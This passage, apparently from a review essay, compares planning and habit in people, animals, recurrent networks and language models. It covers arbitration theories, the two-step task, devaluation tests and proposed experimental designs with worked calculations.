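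In the 2017 experiments, participants learned at the start of each trial whether it would pay the normal amount or five times as much. Kool, Cushman and Gershman (2018) report in *Competition and Cooperation Between Multiple Reinforcement Learning Systems* that people planned more on the high-stakes trials of the revised task, but not on those of the original task, where planning brought no advantage. So they were not simply thinking harder whenever more money was available.

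Multiplying the reward does not make either system's predictions more accurate, so models based only on uncertainty or reliability cannot explain the result. The 2018 review argues that the value-of-information rule cannot readily explain it either. It would help on the revised task if the agent scaled up its stored values for a single high-stakes choice. In the worked example with a standard deviation of 0.2, multiplying them by five would raise the value of information from 0.017 to 0.083, above the cost of 0.025, while the average reward rate, and with it the cost of time, would hardly change. But the same change would predict more planning on the original task too, because the rule assumes that planning always reveals the true values.

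There is independent evidence that planning uses a limited mental resource. In an experiment by Otto and colleagues, described in the same review, people who had to keep numbers in mind during the two-step task showed almost no model-based control. The effort planning takes is harder to measure. Researchers infer it from people's choices, so the theory does not predict how high the stakes have to be before someone plans.

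Kim, Park and colleagues (2019) expected harder tasks to push people toward habit, as they should if effort were the main influence, but the results in *Task complexity interacts with state-space uncertainty in the arbitration* were more complicated. Their 24 participants made two choices in a row to collect tokens whose values changed from trial to trial. The second choice offered two or four options, and an action led to its more likely destination either 90% or 50% of the time.

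The researchers compared 117 versions of a model that extended the one by Lee and colleagues. In the best-fitting version, people relied more on model-based control when they had four options, and less when the transitions were unpredictable. When the task was both complex and unpredictable, model-free control prevailed. The interaction between complexity and unpredictability was only modestly significant in the fitted weights (p = 0.039), and the complex task just added two buttons, so the result is weak evidence about problems with thousands of possible sequences. It does suggest that people will do a harder calculation as long as their own model of the task predicts well enough to make it useful.

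### Habits that store no values

The models so far assume that a habit is a stored estimate of reward. Miller, Ludvig and colleagues call the link between habits and model-free learning tenuous. In an older view from psychology, a situation triggers a habit directly, without any estimate of what the action will bring, and repetition strengthens the habit.

Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig put this view into mathematical form in *Habits without Values* (2019). Each action has a habit strength H between 0 and 1, which changes whenever the agent acts:

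H ← H + η(1 − H), for the action it chose

H ← H − ηH, for every other action

Here η is a learning rate. If η is 0.1, choosing an action 20 times in a row raises its habit strength H from 0 to 0.88, whether or not reward follows. Reward still affects habit strength indirectly, because a goal-directed system initially picks the rewarding actions and so determines what the agent repeats.

This model also reproduces insensitivity to devaluation after long training. Unlike the model-free account, it predicts that an agent choosing between equally unrewarded actions will tend to repeat its earlier choice. People and animals do often repeat recent choices regardless of the result, which fits this prediction, although a single agent could easily have both model-free and repetition-based learning.

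If habits hold no values, a brain cannot decide when to plan by checking how uncertain those values are, so neither the variance comparison nor the value-of-information rule would work as written. In Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig's model, the balance between planning and habit depends instead on how strong the habits are and how much the agent's actions affect the outcome.

### Habit formation without an arbitrator

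A gradual shift toward habit may not require two competing systems at all. Okitsu and Sakai (2026), in *A single reinforcement learning model to unify habit formation and Pavlovian-instrumental interaction*, simulated an agent that always searches a fixed number of steps ahead and then adds a stored estimate of everything beyond that point:

Q(s_t, a_t) = max [r_t + γr_{t+1} + … + γ^D r_{t+D} + γ^{D+1} V(s_{t+D+1})]

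The agent uses its model of the task to predict the rewards r out to depth D, and takes the maximum over all sequences of later actions. V is the stored, model-free value of the situation where the search ends, and γ discounts later rewards. With D set to 2, the search was just deep enough to cover going to the lever, going to the magazine and eating.

Okitsu and Sakai trained agents for between 1 and 40 sessions and then made the food as unpleasant as it had been pleasant. Agents trained for longer reduced their pressing less. The agents learned quickly what each action led to, but V took many sessions to build up because it had to predict reward far into the future. As V came to make up more of each action's value, a change in the food's value made less difference, so control shifted from planning to habit without a separate mechanism to switch it.

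An agent can therefore become less sensitive to devaluation while planning just as much as before. However, a fixed planning depth doesn't explain why rats' pauses fade, and people do seem to adjust how far they look ahead. *Adaptive integration of habits into depth-limited planning defines a habitual goal-directed spectrum* found that time pressure made people plan less deeply in a three-step task, apparently using stored values in place of the steps they no longer considered. Something still has to set the depth, so the problem of arbitration becomes how to decide how far to search. Planning might also work by repeatedly refining a single policy, a possibility discussed later with agents that can choose to stop and plan.

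### Learning when to plan

Any rule that weighs the benefits of planning may defeat its own purpose, because the weighing also takes effort. Keramati and colleagues reply that their calculation is short and uses only means and variances that the habit system already stores. In a 2018 review, Kool and colleagues suggest that the brain could use less effort by learning from experience how well planning and habit each tend to work in a given kind of task. This would resemble the way a model-free learner learns the value of an action, so the decision to plan would itself be close to a habit.

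*Have I done enough planning or should I plan more?* (He, Jain and Lieder, 2022) used a task that makes each step of planning visible, and found that people quickly learned to adjust how much they planned to suit the costs and benefits of planning. *Learning to select computations in recurrent neural circuits* (2026) describes an artificial recurrent network, whose activity carries over from one step to the next, that learned to choose computations by weighing their usefulness against the resources they required. In multi-step tasks, it reproduced characteristic features of human planning.

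### Predictions for a learned agent

These theories apply to an agent that can act with or without planning and for which planning has some cost. A network that does the same amount of calculation before every move saves no time by acting from habit, so it may show only some of the effects below. For an agent that can vary how much it plans, the theories predict more planning under these conditions:

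- The situation is new or has just changed. Planning should fade as the agent gains experience and return after a surprise. If habits come from repetition alone, it should fade with the number of times the agent has repeated an action, even an unrewarded one.
- The stakes are high and planning would improve the choice. Raising the reward should have little effect in a task where planners and non-planners earn the same. Close calls between valuable options should also keep an agent planning, unless the options are so alike that choosing wrongly costs almost nothing.
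- Time is cheap. An agent should plan less under a deadline, or when a pause means missing a steady flow of reward, and more when it can wait for free.
- Its model is reliable. Making the results of actions random should reduce planning even if the rewards stay the same, and a harder problem should increase planning only while the agent can still predict what its actions will do.

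## Networks that look like planners on the two-step task

To check those predictions on an artificial network, researchers need a way to tell from its choices whether it is planning. With people, they most often use the two-step task, which Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011) introduced in *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors*. A devaluation test changes the value of an outcome once, whereas the values of several outcomes drift continually in the two-step task, so every trial is a small test of whether the chooser takes the changes into account.

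### One trial worked through

Each trial begins with a choice between two symbols, A and B. Choosing A leads to a pink screen 70% of the time and a blue screen otherwise, and choosing B does the reverse. Each screen offers a choice between two more symbols, each of which pays money with its own probability, which drifts between 25% and 75%. Participants knew that A and B each led mainly to one screen and that this would not change, but they had to discover which led where.

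Suppose a learner starts with every value at 0.5 and moves a value halfway toward each new result. It chooses A, reaches the blue screen by the rare route, picks a symbol there and wins.

A simple model-free learner credits the win to its first choice. A rises to 0.75, B stays at 0.5, and the learner tends to choose A again. A model-based learner credits the win to the blue symbol, which makes the blue screen worth 0.75, and then works out what each first choice is worth:

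Q(A) = 0.7 × 0.50 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.575

Q(B) = 0.3 × 0.50 + 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.675

It switches to B, the more reliable way back to the blue screen. The standard analysis measures the stay probability, which is how often the learner repeats its first choice after each kind of trial:

| Previous trial | Model-free learner | Model-based learner |
|---|---|---|
| Common transition, reward | Tends to stay | Tends to stay |
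| Rare transition, reward | Tends to stay | Tends to switch |
| Common transition, no reward | Tends to switch | Tends to switch |
| Rare transition, no reward | Tends to switch | Tends to stay |

The 17 adults in the original experiment, who each completed about 200 trials, behaved like a mixture of the two learners. Rewards made them more likely to stay overall, but less so after a rare transition. Daw and colleagues fitted a blend of the two learners to each person's choices, and the median weight on the model-based learner was 39%. They held that weight constant for each person, whereas the arbitration models in the previous section let it change from trial to trial.

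### A network with the model-based pattern

In *Learning to Reinforcement Learn*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) trained a small recurrent network on a version of this task, using a model-free rule to adjust its weights over many short episodes. In each episode, one of the two second-stage states gave a reward 90% of the time and the other 10%, and the network had to find out which was which. It received its last action and last reward as inputs, so its activity could carry a record of the episode so far.

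The researchers then froze the weights and tested the network on new episodes, so anything it learned during the test had to be stored in its activity. The network still adapted to each episode, and its stay probabilities followed the model-based column of the table. Without the reward input, it performed at chance. Wang and colleagues call this meta-reinforcement learning, in which a slow learning rule shapes the weights until the network's activity carries out a second, faster kind of learning.

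Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick (2018) repeated the result in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system* with longer episodes, in which the better state could switch at any time. They also compared the network's reward prediction errors with those of a model-based planner and a model-free algorithm. The planner's errors accounted for 89% of the variance in the network's errors, and the model-free errors accounted for practically none beyond that.

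This is weaker evidence than it looks that model-free training had produced a planner, because the reference planner also kept track of which of the two states was currently better, and a learner can do that without planning. The 2016 paper had already included the caveat that the behaviour allowed other interpretations.

### Habits that pass for plans

Those other interpretations come from *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015), which simulated several learners on a simplified task. Each second-stage state had one option, common transitions occurred 80% of the time, and reward probabilities of 80% and 20% swapped every 50 trials.

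Even the simple model-free learner, which ignored transitions, now showed part of the model-based pattern because of a statistical artefact. When this learner makes the better first choice, it usually does so because its stored values already favour that choice strongly, so it will probably repeat it whatever happens next. Better choices lead to a rare transition without reward 16% of the time and to a rare transition with reward 4% of the time. For worse choices, these figures are reversed. The learner therefore stays more often after unrewarded rare transitions than after unrewarded common ones, because the rare ones more often follow better choices. Akam and colleagues removed the artefact by including in the analysis whether each choice had been the better one.

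The artefact alone probably doesn't explain Wang and colleagues' results, because the simple learner still shows the usual model-free response to reward, while the networks showed a purely model-based pattern. The other two learners that Akam and colleagues simulated are harder to rule out.

One agent that looks like a planner uses the last trial's result as a cue. It treats each combination of state (blue or pink) and outcome (reward or no reward) as a separate situation, and learns by model-free reinforcement which first choice earns the most reward in each. The resulting four habits, such as choosing B after a reward in the blue state, together reproduce every row of the table. Only the last trial affects this agent's choice, whereas a planner's values also reflect earlier rewards, so an analysis of several past trials can distinguish it from a planner. Wang and colleagues ran such an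 analysis in 2018, and their network's choices resembled those of rats in which the same analysis had ruled out a simpler model-free mechanism.

The other learner, which Akam and colleagues call the latent-state agent, passes that check too. It assumes that the world is always in one of two hidden conditions, "pink is good" or "blue is good", and updates its belief by Bayes' rule. If it starts undecided and then receives a reward in the blue state, its belief becomes

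P(blue is good) = (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.8

It then lowers this slightly, to about 0.79, because the conditions may have just swapped. A second reward in the blue state would raise it to about 0.94. The agent then follows a fixed rule of choosing B if blue is probably good, without working out where B leads. This rule is a habit triggered by a belief rather than by something the agent can see.

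Training for reward does little to favor planning over the latent-state strategy. On the simplified task, the planner earned a reward on 64.9% of trials and the latent-state agent did about as well, while the simple model-free learner earned a reward on 59.4%. Akam and colleagues could tell the planner and the latent-state agent apart by fitting both models to very large sets of simulated choices. They expected this to be much harder with the smaller data sets from animals and people, but a researcher can collect as many choices as needed from a trained network.

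In a conference abstract, *What do meta-reinforcement learning networks learn in two-stage decision-making?*, Li and Mattar (2022) trained recurrent networks on the task and fitted several families of models to the networks' choice probabilities. Model-based and latent-state models fitted best overall, but only the latent-state model matched the probabilities trial by trial. The networks' internal activity clustered by the last second-stage state and whether it had been rewarded. With more training, the networks moved closer to the latent-state solution. *What is Going on Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?* (2021) suggests something similar for even simpler problems. Its agents had to work out which of two levers gave a reward, or which end of a corridor held one, and the information they carried from one attempt to the next appeared to be a belief about which task they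 were in.

The best available evidence suggests that networks like Wang and colleagues' learn a sophisticated habit. This evidence is not conclusive, because Li and Mattar did not examine the original networks and their abstract leaves out much of the detail needed to judge the fits. But the original networks had no obvious need to plan. Where each action led never changed during their training, so a fixed rule from belief to action would always have worked.

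People may take the same shortcut. A demanding second task normally disrupts the model-based pattern, but people still show it after extensive practice. Akam and colleagues suggest that practice may have replaced planning with a latent-state strategy.

They also proposed a better test, in which the transitions occasionally reverse, so that A starts leading mainly to the blue screen. The rule "if blue is good, choose B" then fails, while a planner only has to update its knowledge of where A and B lead. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* describes a version for animals that includes reversals for this reason, and *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle* uses a version that explicitly signals each reversal.

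The results for a trained network depend on whether the reversals first occur during training or after the weights are frozen. If they occur during training, the network can learn a larger set of hidden conditions, one for each combination of good state and transition rule, with a response for each. If they first occur after the weights are frozen, even a network that plans may fail, because its knowledge of the transitions may be fixed in those weights. Passing the test with reversals that are new to the network would therefore be much more convincing evidence of planning than passing with reversals it was trained on, but failing with new reversals would be hard to interpret.

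### Stored predictions of where actions lead

Between habit and planning lies another strategy that can look model-based. A learner can store, for each situation, a prediction of which situations it will go on to visit. This is the successor representation. If M(s, s′) is the expected number of future visits to s′ starting from s, with later visits counting for less, and R(s′) is the reward in s′, then

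V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) × R(s′)

where the sum is over all situations s′. The learner can build up M from its own experience with the same kind of prediction error that drives model-free learning. When it has to choose, it multiplies the stored visits by the current rewards and adds them up, without working through any sequence of steps.

Because R is separate from M, a change in reward alters every value at once. A rat with this representation would stop pressing for spoiled food. On a two-step task with fixed transitions, it would also choose much as a planner does. But if the transitions change, M stays out of date until the learner has travelled the affected routes again.

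An experiment can separate the two by changing either the rewards or the routes. Suppose that door 1 leads to room 3 and then to room 5, which holds $10, while door 2 leads to room 4 and then to room 6, which holds $1. After learning this, people prefer door 1. They then start only from rooms 3 and 4, without passing through the doors. For one group, the experimenter swaps the two rewards. For the other, the experimenter changes the routes instead, so that room 3 leads to room 6 and room 4 to room 5. Both groups learn that room 3 now earns $1 and room 4 earns $10. The experimenter then asks them to choose a door.

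| What the learner has stored | Choice after the rewards swap | Choice after the routes swap |
|---|---|---|
| A value for each door and room (model-free) | Door 1 | Door 1 |
| Predicted visits (successor representation) | Door 2 | Door 1 |
| Individual steps from place to place (model-based) | Door 2 | Door 2 |

After the routes swap, the successor representation still predicts that door 1 leads to room 5, because the learner has not been through door 1 since the change. A planner predicts room 6 by combining the old step from door 1 to room 3 with the new step from room 3 to room 6. Momennejad, Russek and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind in 2017. People adjusted to both changes but more fully to the change in reward, as they would if they combined stored predictions with some planning.

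This affects how to read the devaluation results described earlier. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* proposes that one part of the striatum may hold values computed from a successor representation, while the dorsolateral part holds ordinary model-free values. Disabling the dorsolateral part would then leave an animal sensitive to devaluation, as it did in Manusky and colleagues' overtrained mice. On this account, the mice would have gone back to using a stored prediction of what pressing leads to, which doesn't require planning at the moment of choice.

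### Language models on the task

In 2022, Binz and Schulz reported that the language model GPT-3 showed signs of model-based learning on a written version of the two-step task. CogBench, a set of psychological tests for language models published in 2024, included the task and found that models behaved in a more model-based way when a prompt told them to consider the problem in general terms first. Both results are based on patterns of choice, so the objections that Akam and colleagues raised against the recurrent networks apply to them too. The models' training data may also have included descriptions of the task and the best way to play it.

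More recent work has mostly tested how well a language model predicts people's choices. Centaur is a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 fine-tuned on more than ten million decisions from 160 psychology experiments. It predicts human choices on the two-step task unusually well. Its developers took this and a match to brain scans as evidence that it resembles human cognition internally.

Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) dispute that inference in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*. They gave general-purpose language models a document describing the task's rewards, without training them on human choices, and measured how well the models predicted 300 human decisions. The score is the average negative logarithm of the probability a model gave to the person's choice, so lower is better. The last column converts the score into a typical probability.

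| Predictor | Score | Typical probability of the person's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Centaur | 0.51 | 60% |
| Llama 4 Maverick with the document | 0.54 | 58% |
| GPT-5.1 with the document | 0.55 | 58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with the document | 0.56 | 57% |
| DeepSeek-R1 with the document | 0.58 | 56% |
| Blend of model-based and model-free learning | 0.61 | 54% |
| Llama 3.1 without further training | 0.63 | 53% |
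| Guessing | 0.69 | 50% |

The general-purpose models, which newer ones have since overtaken, scored nearly as well as Centaur. Da Pelo and colleagues conclude that a good score cannot show that a system works the way people do, because quite different systems can score well.

Da Pelo and colleagues' comparison is weaker than the table suggests. They had to estimate the probabilities by asking each model the same question 150 times, whereas Centaur's developers could read them off directly. More seriously, when they removed the current trial's reward from the document, which a person choosing a symbol does not yet know, the score rose to 0.67 for Llama 4 Maverick and 0.69 for GPT-5.1, about the level of guessing. The good scores are therefore weak evidence of how these models learn or plan, though they do support the general point that a system can score well for reasons unrelated to the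 mechanism of interest.

Da Pelo and colleagues go further and criticize Centaur for having no mechanism that combines transition probabilities with the values of later states. They infer this from its design, which includes no explicit table of transitions. But a network can learn computations that its design doesn't make explicit, so only examining its activity could show whether Centaur plans.

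### A foraging agent and what its activity predicts

The two-step task may be too small to require planning, since a few well-chosen habits solve it. Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) studied a much richer setting in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*. Their agent lives on a 96-by-96 grid and sees only the 9-by-11 area around it. It has to find cows to eat and lakes to drink from, avoid predators, and sleep. Eating the cows in one area depletes them for a while, so the agent has to move on and come back later. It earns reward for keeping its health, food, water and energy above half. The agent is a recurrent network trained with a model-free method, and unlike some agents described later, it has no separate action for planning.

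In a new arena the trained agent first explored in widening loops, then began returning directly to places where it had found food. Simmons-Edler and colleagues found that it preferred places it had visited recently, and those where it had seen more cows, eaten less often and met fewer predators. A network without recurrence did much worse, which suggests that the agent relied on memory.

These choices show that the agent used what it had learned about an arena during its current visit, with its weights frozen. They are weaker evidence of planning. An agent could learn that places with many cows and few predators are worth approaching, then go to whichever remembered place scores highest, without predicting what would happen on the way or after it arrived. Partway through training, the agent also changed abruptly from waiting near its starting point to travelling long distances. Either the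 onset of planning or a new habit of exploring could produce that change.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues trained a simple probe to read the agent's position from its network's activity. The probe predicted where the agent would be 50 to 100 steps later better than a baseline built from the agent's average movement. This evidence seems more direct at first, but the same activity also contained information about where the agent had been.

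The researchers also trained the network to report its current position relative to its starting point. When they removed this extra objective, the probe no longer did better than the baseline. The clearest internal sign of planning-like behaviour therefore depended on the extra objective, although the paper describes the behaviour as emerging from model-free training alone. Agents trained without the objective also did worse in large arenas, though not in small ones, so information about their position probably helped them.

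The other limitation is that activity can predict an agent's future position without the agent using any prediction. Carr and Watson's rats followed a memorised route, so anyone who knew how far along it a rat was could have forecast its position several seconds later. The foraging agent's present position and habitual direction of travel might likewise be enough for the probe to predict where it will be. The researchers did not test whether altering the activity that encodes the future position changed where the agent went, so they did not establish that it looks ahead.

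## How to run a devaluation test on a neural network

A devaluation test checks whether an outcome's present value controls an action, which is a narrower question than the one the two-step task addresses. The test is hard to run on a trained network because the change in value has to reach the network. A rat that fell ill after eating a food dislikes that food. But in most reinforcement learning, reward is a number that the training program uses to adjust the weights, and the network never receives it as input. If an experimenter freezes the weights and then sets an outcome's reward to zero, the network will act exactly as before, whether or not it plans.

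The experimenter therefore has to convey the change through something the network observes, through an instruction, or through further training.

### Three routes for a change in value

How a response was learned can matter even when the resulting behaviour looks the same. Schulz and Scheuber cite an experiment by Olsson and Phelps in which people learned to fear a face by receiving shocks, by watching someone else receive them, or by being told that shocks would follow. All three groups reacted to the face when they could see it. When it appeared too briefly for them to notice, the group that had only been told about the shocks no longer reacted.

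A network's observations can include an input that indicates what each outcome is worth, such as a number or a picture of the current goal. The network has to learn what this input means during training. If training covers every combination of cue and value, the network can pass the test by learning a separate habit for each one, much as the habits in the previous section reproduced the planner's choices. A stricter test would leave some combinations out of training. For example, the network could learn that a signal makes apples worthless while in places where apples are lying around, then be tested with that signal in front of a lever that produces apples, where the signal has never appeared before.

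**Instruction.** Experimenters can devalue an outcome for people by telling them that it has lost its value. In *Distributed activity in the human posterior putamen distinguishes goal-directed from habitual control*, participants collected gold and silver coins in separate virtual piggy banks, then learned that one bank was full. The same approach suits a language model if the instruction names the outcome but not the response. To act on "silver coins are now worthless", the model has to connect a response with silver coins, but it can obey "stop pressing left" without making that connection.

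If an experimenter tries to devalue an outcome by listing a new reward for it in the prompt, such as zero, the model's choices may not change. *Imitation Dominates Reinforcement* (2026) examined language models that improve over repeated attempts with their earlier actions and rewards in context. On ScienceWorld, a set of text-based science tasks, reversing the numerical rewards made no distinguishable difference to performance, but reversing verbal labels such as "failure" and "success" made it worse.

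**Further training.** *The LoCA Regret* (2020) introduced a test of this kind for agents that learn by trial and error, and *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues, 2022) simplified it. The agent first learns to reach either of two end points, one worth 4 and the other worth 2. The experimenter then cuts the larger reward to 1 and trains the agent only in a small zone around that end point, which it cannot leave until the episode ends. The agent gets no explicit signal that anything has changed, as *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (2023) specifies. The experimenter then freezes learning and starts the agent from points all over the environment. If the agent has combined the new reward with what it knows about the routes, it should head for the other end point from almost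 everywhere outside the zone.

PlaNet and DreamerV2, two systems that learn a model of their environment from images, adapted poorly. MuZero had already failed the 2020 version. Wan and colleagues also tried three simple agents with explicit models in a small grid world. All three did about equally well in the original task, but only one adapted. During retraining, it recalculated the values of randomly chosen locations, including ones it was not visiting. The second agent recalculated only the value of its current location, and the third predicted two steps ahead as if it would keep following its old route.

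Failing this test doesn't show that an agent lacks a model, since two model-based agents failed it. Passing doesn't show that an agent plans at the moment of choice either, because the agent that adapted had spread the new reward through its stored values before the final test. The score can also be misleading. A model-free learner earned more than the two model-based agents that failed because it kept going to the old end point and collecting 1, while they mostly moved back and forth and earned nothing.

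### The design by Schulz and Scheuber

Schulz and Scheuber proposed a fuller test in November 2026. They wanted to know whether an agent that keeps responding for worthless outcomes has weak goal-directed control or an overly strong habit, which are competing explanations of compulsive behaviour in people. They have not run the experiment, so what follows is their proposal and predictions.

1. Train an agent with rewards to give particular responses to particular cues. Train one copy briefly and an identical copy at length.
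2. Make one outcome worthless. The experimenter can do this silently, in a separate phase where that outcome earns no reward, or can simply tell the agent.
3. Test both copies without feedback.
4. Test whether each copy can identify which outcome each response earns.
5. Silence the pathway that links cues directly to responses, and see whether the agent becomes sensitive to the outcome's value.
6. Give another copy a description of the training history in words, without training it, and test that "told copy" too.

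The two explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Brief and extended training | Knowledge of outcomes | Silencing the cue-to-response pathway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak goal-directed control | Similar insensitivity after both | Impaired | Does not restore sensitivity |
| Excess habit | Insensitivity only after extended training | Intact | Restores sensitivity |

Schulz and Scheuber give the most weight to silencing. Published work on habits already describes the excess-habit pattern in the two behavioural columns, so a language model might reproduce it from its training data. Silencing changes the network but not its input, so the input can't explain any resulting change in behaviour. But silencing works only if an experimenter can separate the agent's habitual and goal-directed components, and a network trained as a single system may not have separable ones. Experimenters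 also can't use this design to tell whether a habit comes from stored reward or from repetition alone, because both accounts predict the excess-habit pattern.

As in the rat experiment, an agent that is devalued silently should meet the worthless outcome without the original cue or response.

### A worked example and its controls

A convenient score for the test is

devaluation index = (V − D) / (V + D)

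where V is the number of choices of the response that earns the still-valued outcome and D the number for the devalued one. Suppose that each copy makes 100 choices. If the briefly trained copy chooses the valued response 80 times and the other 20 times, its index is (80 − 20) / 100 = 0.6. If the copy with extended training splits its choices 52 to 48, its index is 0.04. An agent that ignores the change scores about 0, if it had no earlier preference, and one that abandons the devalued response scores 1.

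With 100 independent choices, the standard error of an index near zero is about 0.1, so an index of 0.04 is indistinguishable from no effect. With 10,000 choices, which would be impractical with a rat but easy with a network, the standard error would be about 0.01, and the same index would show that value still had a small influence.

The index alone doesn't show how much an agent responds or which response it preferred before devaluation. An agent that responds only ten times, split 8 to 2, also scores 0.6, although it has nearly stopped responding. And if the extensively trained copy had favoured the devalued response by 70 to 30 before devaluation, its index would have risen from −0.4 to 0.04, a considerable change. The experimenter therefore needs the total number of responses and a baseline, either from before devaluation or from a copy whose outcomes kept their value.

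Even if those checks pass and the extensively trained copy ignores the devaluation, the behavior could have several causes besides habit.

**Incapacity.** The briefly trained copy's score of 0.6 shows that this kind of network can pass, but long training may have damaged the other copy in general or left it less able to learn anything new, including that the outcome is now worthless. The experimenter can check for this by testing unrelated abilities, or by giving another copy the brief training and then the remaining training steps on neutral material. If that copy also ignores devaluation, the amount of training explains the result better than practice of the response does. The experimenter can also offer both outcomes directly, without the trained cues, as in a consumption test. An agent that still picks the worthless one has probably not registered the change. Wan and colleagues use similar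 safeguards. They classify an agent as unable to adapt only if it first mastered the original task, and they retrain it everywhere in the environment with the new rewards to see whether it can learn the changed task at all.

An agent may keep choosing the devalued response because it doesn't know which outcome each response produces. If the extensively trained copy names the right outcome for 95% of responses, ignorance is an unlikely explanation. If there are two outcomes and it is right only half the time, it may have no basis for avoiding the devalued response. A correct answer doesn't guarantee that the agent can act on it. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) tested Google's Gemma 2 models on simple choice problems. The models' written reasoning was correct 87% of the time, but in 64% of those cases they still chose the highest-reward option they had already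 tried instead of exploring. Habit is only one possible reason for such a gap between reasoning and action.

The told copy, which reads a description of the training instead of undergoing it, tests whether the result could come from imitating text about habits. If it also scores about 0.04, the experiment can't distinguish the effect of training from the effect of reading about it. If it scores 0.6, training did something that the description did not. This conclusion holds only if the told copy can use a similar description in a separate task, since a small model might ignore any description. When the change is in the prompt instead of the weights, Schulz and Scheuber recommend asking models from other developers to forecast the result. If they predict it correctly, the result may be just a plausible continuation of the text.

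These controls are rare. Schulz and Scheuber audited 43 studies that applied psychiatric terms to machines or induced comparable states in them, and none of the studies of text-trained machines used a told copy or a measured forecast. Even with a told copy, rewards could strengthen a character that the model had learned from text, such as one who stubbornly sticks to habits, and testing for that requires a separate intervention. A network that has never been trained on language avoids the whole problem.

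If the extensively trained copy passes these checks, silencing its cue-to-response pathway becomes informative. The excess-habit explanation would have strong support if silencing changed the copy's choices from 52 and 48 to 75 and 25, for an index of 0.5, and left its other abilities intact. If the index stayed at 0.04, goal-directed control might be weak, or the experimenter might have silenced the wrong pathway.

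### A simple policy and a flexible one

Some simulated agents have separate habitual and flexible parts because their designers built them that way. The agent in *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control*, by Moskovitz and colleagues, has two recurrent networks of the same size that receive the same inputs. One learns a flexible policy, π, which always chooses the action. The other learns a simpler default policy, π₀, by imitating the flexible one. Training maximizes

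E_π[R] − λ[L(π₀) + L(π | π₀)]

E_π[R] is the expected reward under the flexible policy. L(π₀) is the amount of information needed to describe the default policy, and L(π | π₀) is the extra amount needed to describe the flexible policy to someone who already has the default. The weight λ sets how much reward the agent will give up for a shorter description. In practice, noise in the default network's weights limits how much information they can hold, and the extra amount is a divergence between the two policies:

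D(π‖π₀) = Σ π(a) × ln[π(a) / π₀(a)]

where the sum is over the available actions a.

Moskovitz and colleagues trained the agent to walk to whichever of two goals a cue indicated. One goal came up in 90% of episodes and the other in 10%. The intact agent reached both. When they removed the flexible network, the agent ignored the cue and always walked to the more frequent goal. The default network had learned to ignore the cue, without being programmed to, because a policy that does so is simpler and usually right.

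The divergence between the policies shows when the flexible one overrides the default. In the Stroop task, the agent must either read a colour word or name its ink colour. Reading was more frequent in training, so the default policy reads the word. If the word "red" appears in blue and the task is to name the ink, the default might give "red" a probability of 0.9 while the flexible policy gives "blue" 0.9. The divergence is then 0.9 × ln 9 − 0.1 × ln 9 = 1.76. If both policies give "red" a probability of 0.9, the divergence is zero. In the simulations, the divergence was highest when the agent had to name an ink colour that conflicted with the word, and it closely followed the agent's response times.

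This measure is useful for a network that has both policies, but it detects only a departure from the default. The flexible policy could depart from the default by using a more complicated habit, without predicting any consequences.

This agent also chose between a lever press and leisure at the start of the report. The longer it had earned points for pressing the lever, the more it kept pressing after the points stopped. That was an omission test; a contingency version left the value of leisure unchanged. Practice had gradually copied lever pressing into the default policy, and the divergence penalty then penalized the flexible policy for doing anything else. Removing the default policy reduced the effect.

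*A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control* does not report a true devaluation test, because its procedures change what the actions earn and the agent keeps learning from the results. The agent's design also poses a problem for the silencing prediction. The default policy influences behaviour by shaping what the flexible policy learns, and it never selects an action in the intact agent. Removing it after the weights are frozen would therefore not change the agent's behaviour, even though the agent had acquired something very like a habit.

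### Habits and goals as two versions of an intention

Han, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Habits and Goals in Synergy*, combined the two kinds of control differently. Their agent acts on an internal variable that they call an intention, which takes the form of a probability distribution. The habitual intention, p, does not depend on a goal. The goal-directed intention, q, does. Both feed the same network for choosing movements, so skills learned through one are available to the other. The agent learns by minimizing a quantity called free energy, along with an ordinary reinforcement-learning objective:

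free energy = prediction error + D(q‖p)

The prediction error measures how badly the agent predicts what it will see, and D penalizes a goal-directed intention that differs greatly from the habitual one. To plan, the agent searches for an intention whose predicted view matches a picture of the goal, while D still penalizes differences from the habitual intention.

In the 2023 version, the habitual intention had a fixed distribution, and the agent learned its habits before it planned. Han, Doya and colleagues (2024), in *Synergizing habits and goals with variational Bayes*, let it depend on what the agent sees, so that it can become more precise with practice. The agent then averages the two intentions, weighting each by the inverse of its variance:

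habit's share = (1/σ_p²) / (1/σ_p² + 1/σ_q²)

Here σ_p and σ_q are the standard deviations of the habitual and goal-directed intentions. If both are 0.5, each intention gets half the weight. If practice reduces σ_p to 0.25, the habitual intention's weight rises to 16 / (16 + 4), or 80%. The agent also stops its search early once the combined intention is precise enough, so practised behaviour takes less computation.

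This version did include a simulated devaluation. Agents with a camera learned to leave a T-shaped maze by the left exit, which paid 1,000 points. The researchers then removed that reward and made the right exit, worth 500 points, the goal. They examined the first two attempts by 50 agents at each level of training. Agents with 40,000 or 80,000 steps of training clearly switched to the right exit. Those with 160,000 or 320,000 steps switched much less, and some agents started toward the left exit before turning back.

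This is the closest simulation to a rat experiment, but it skips the important step of working out from the lost reward that a new goal is needed. Han and colleagues supplied the new goal themselves by replacing the agent's picture of the left exit with one of the right exit. The test shows whether a new goal can overcome a practised movement. The agent also kept learning, although two attempts left little time for this to matter.

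The goal-directed part of the overtrained agents was also slow to adjust over a longer period, possibly because the penalty had tied it to the habit. If overtraining can impair both parts at once, a real network might not clearly match either row of Schulz and Scheuber's table.

### Nearest evidence from language models

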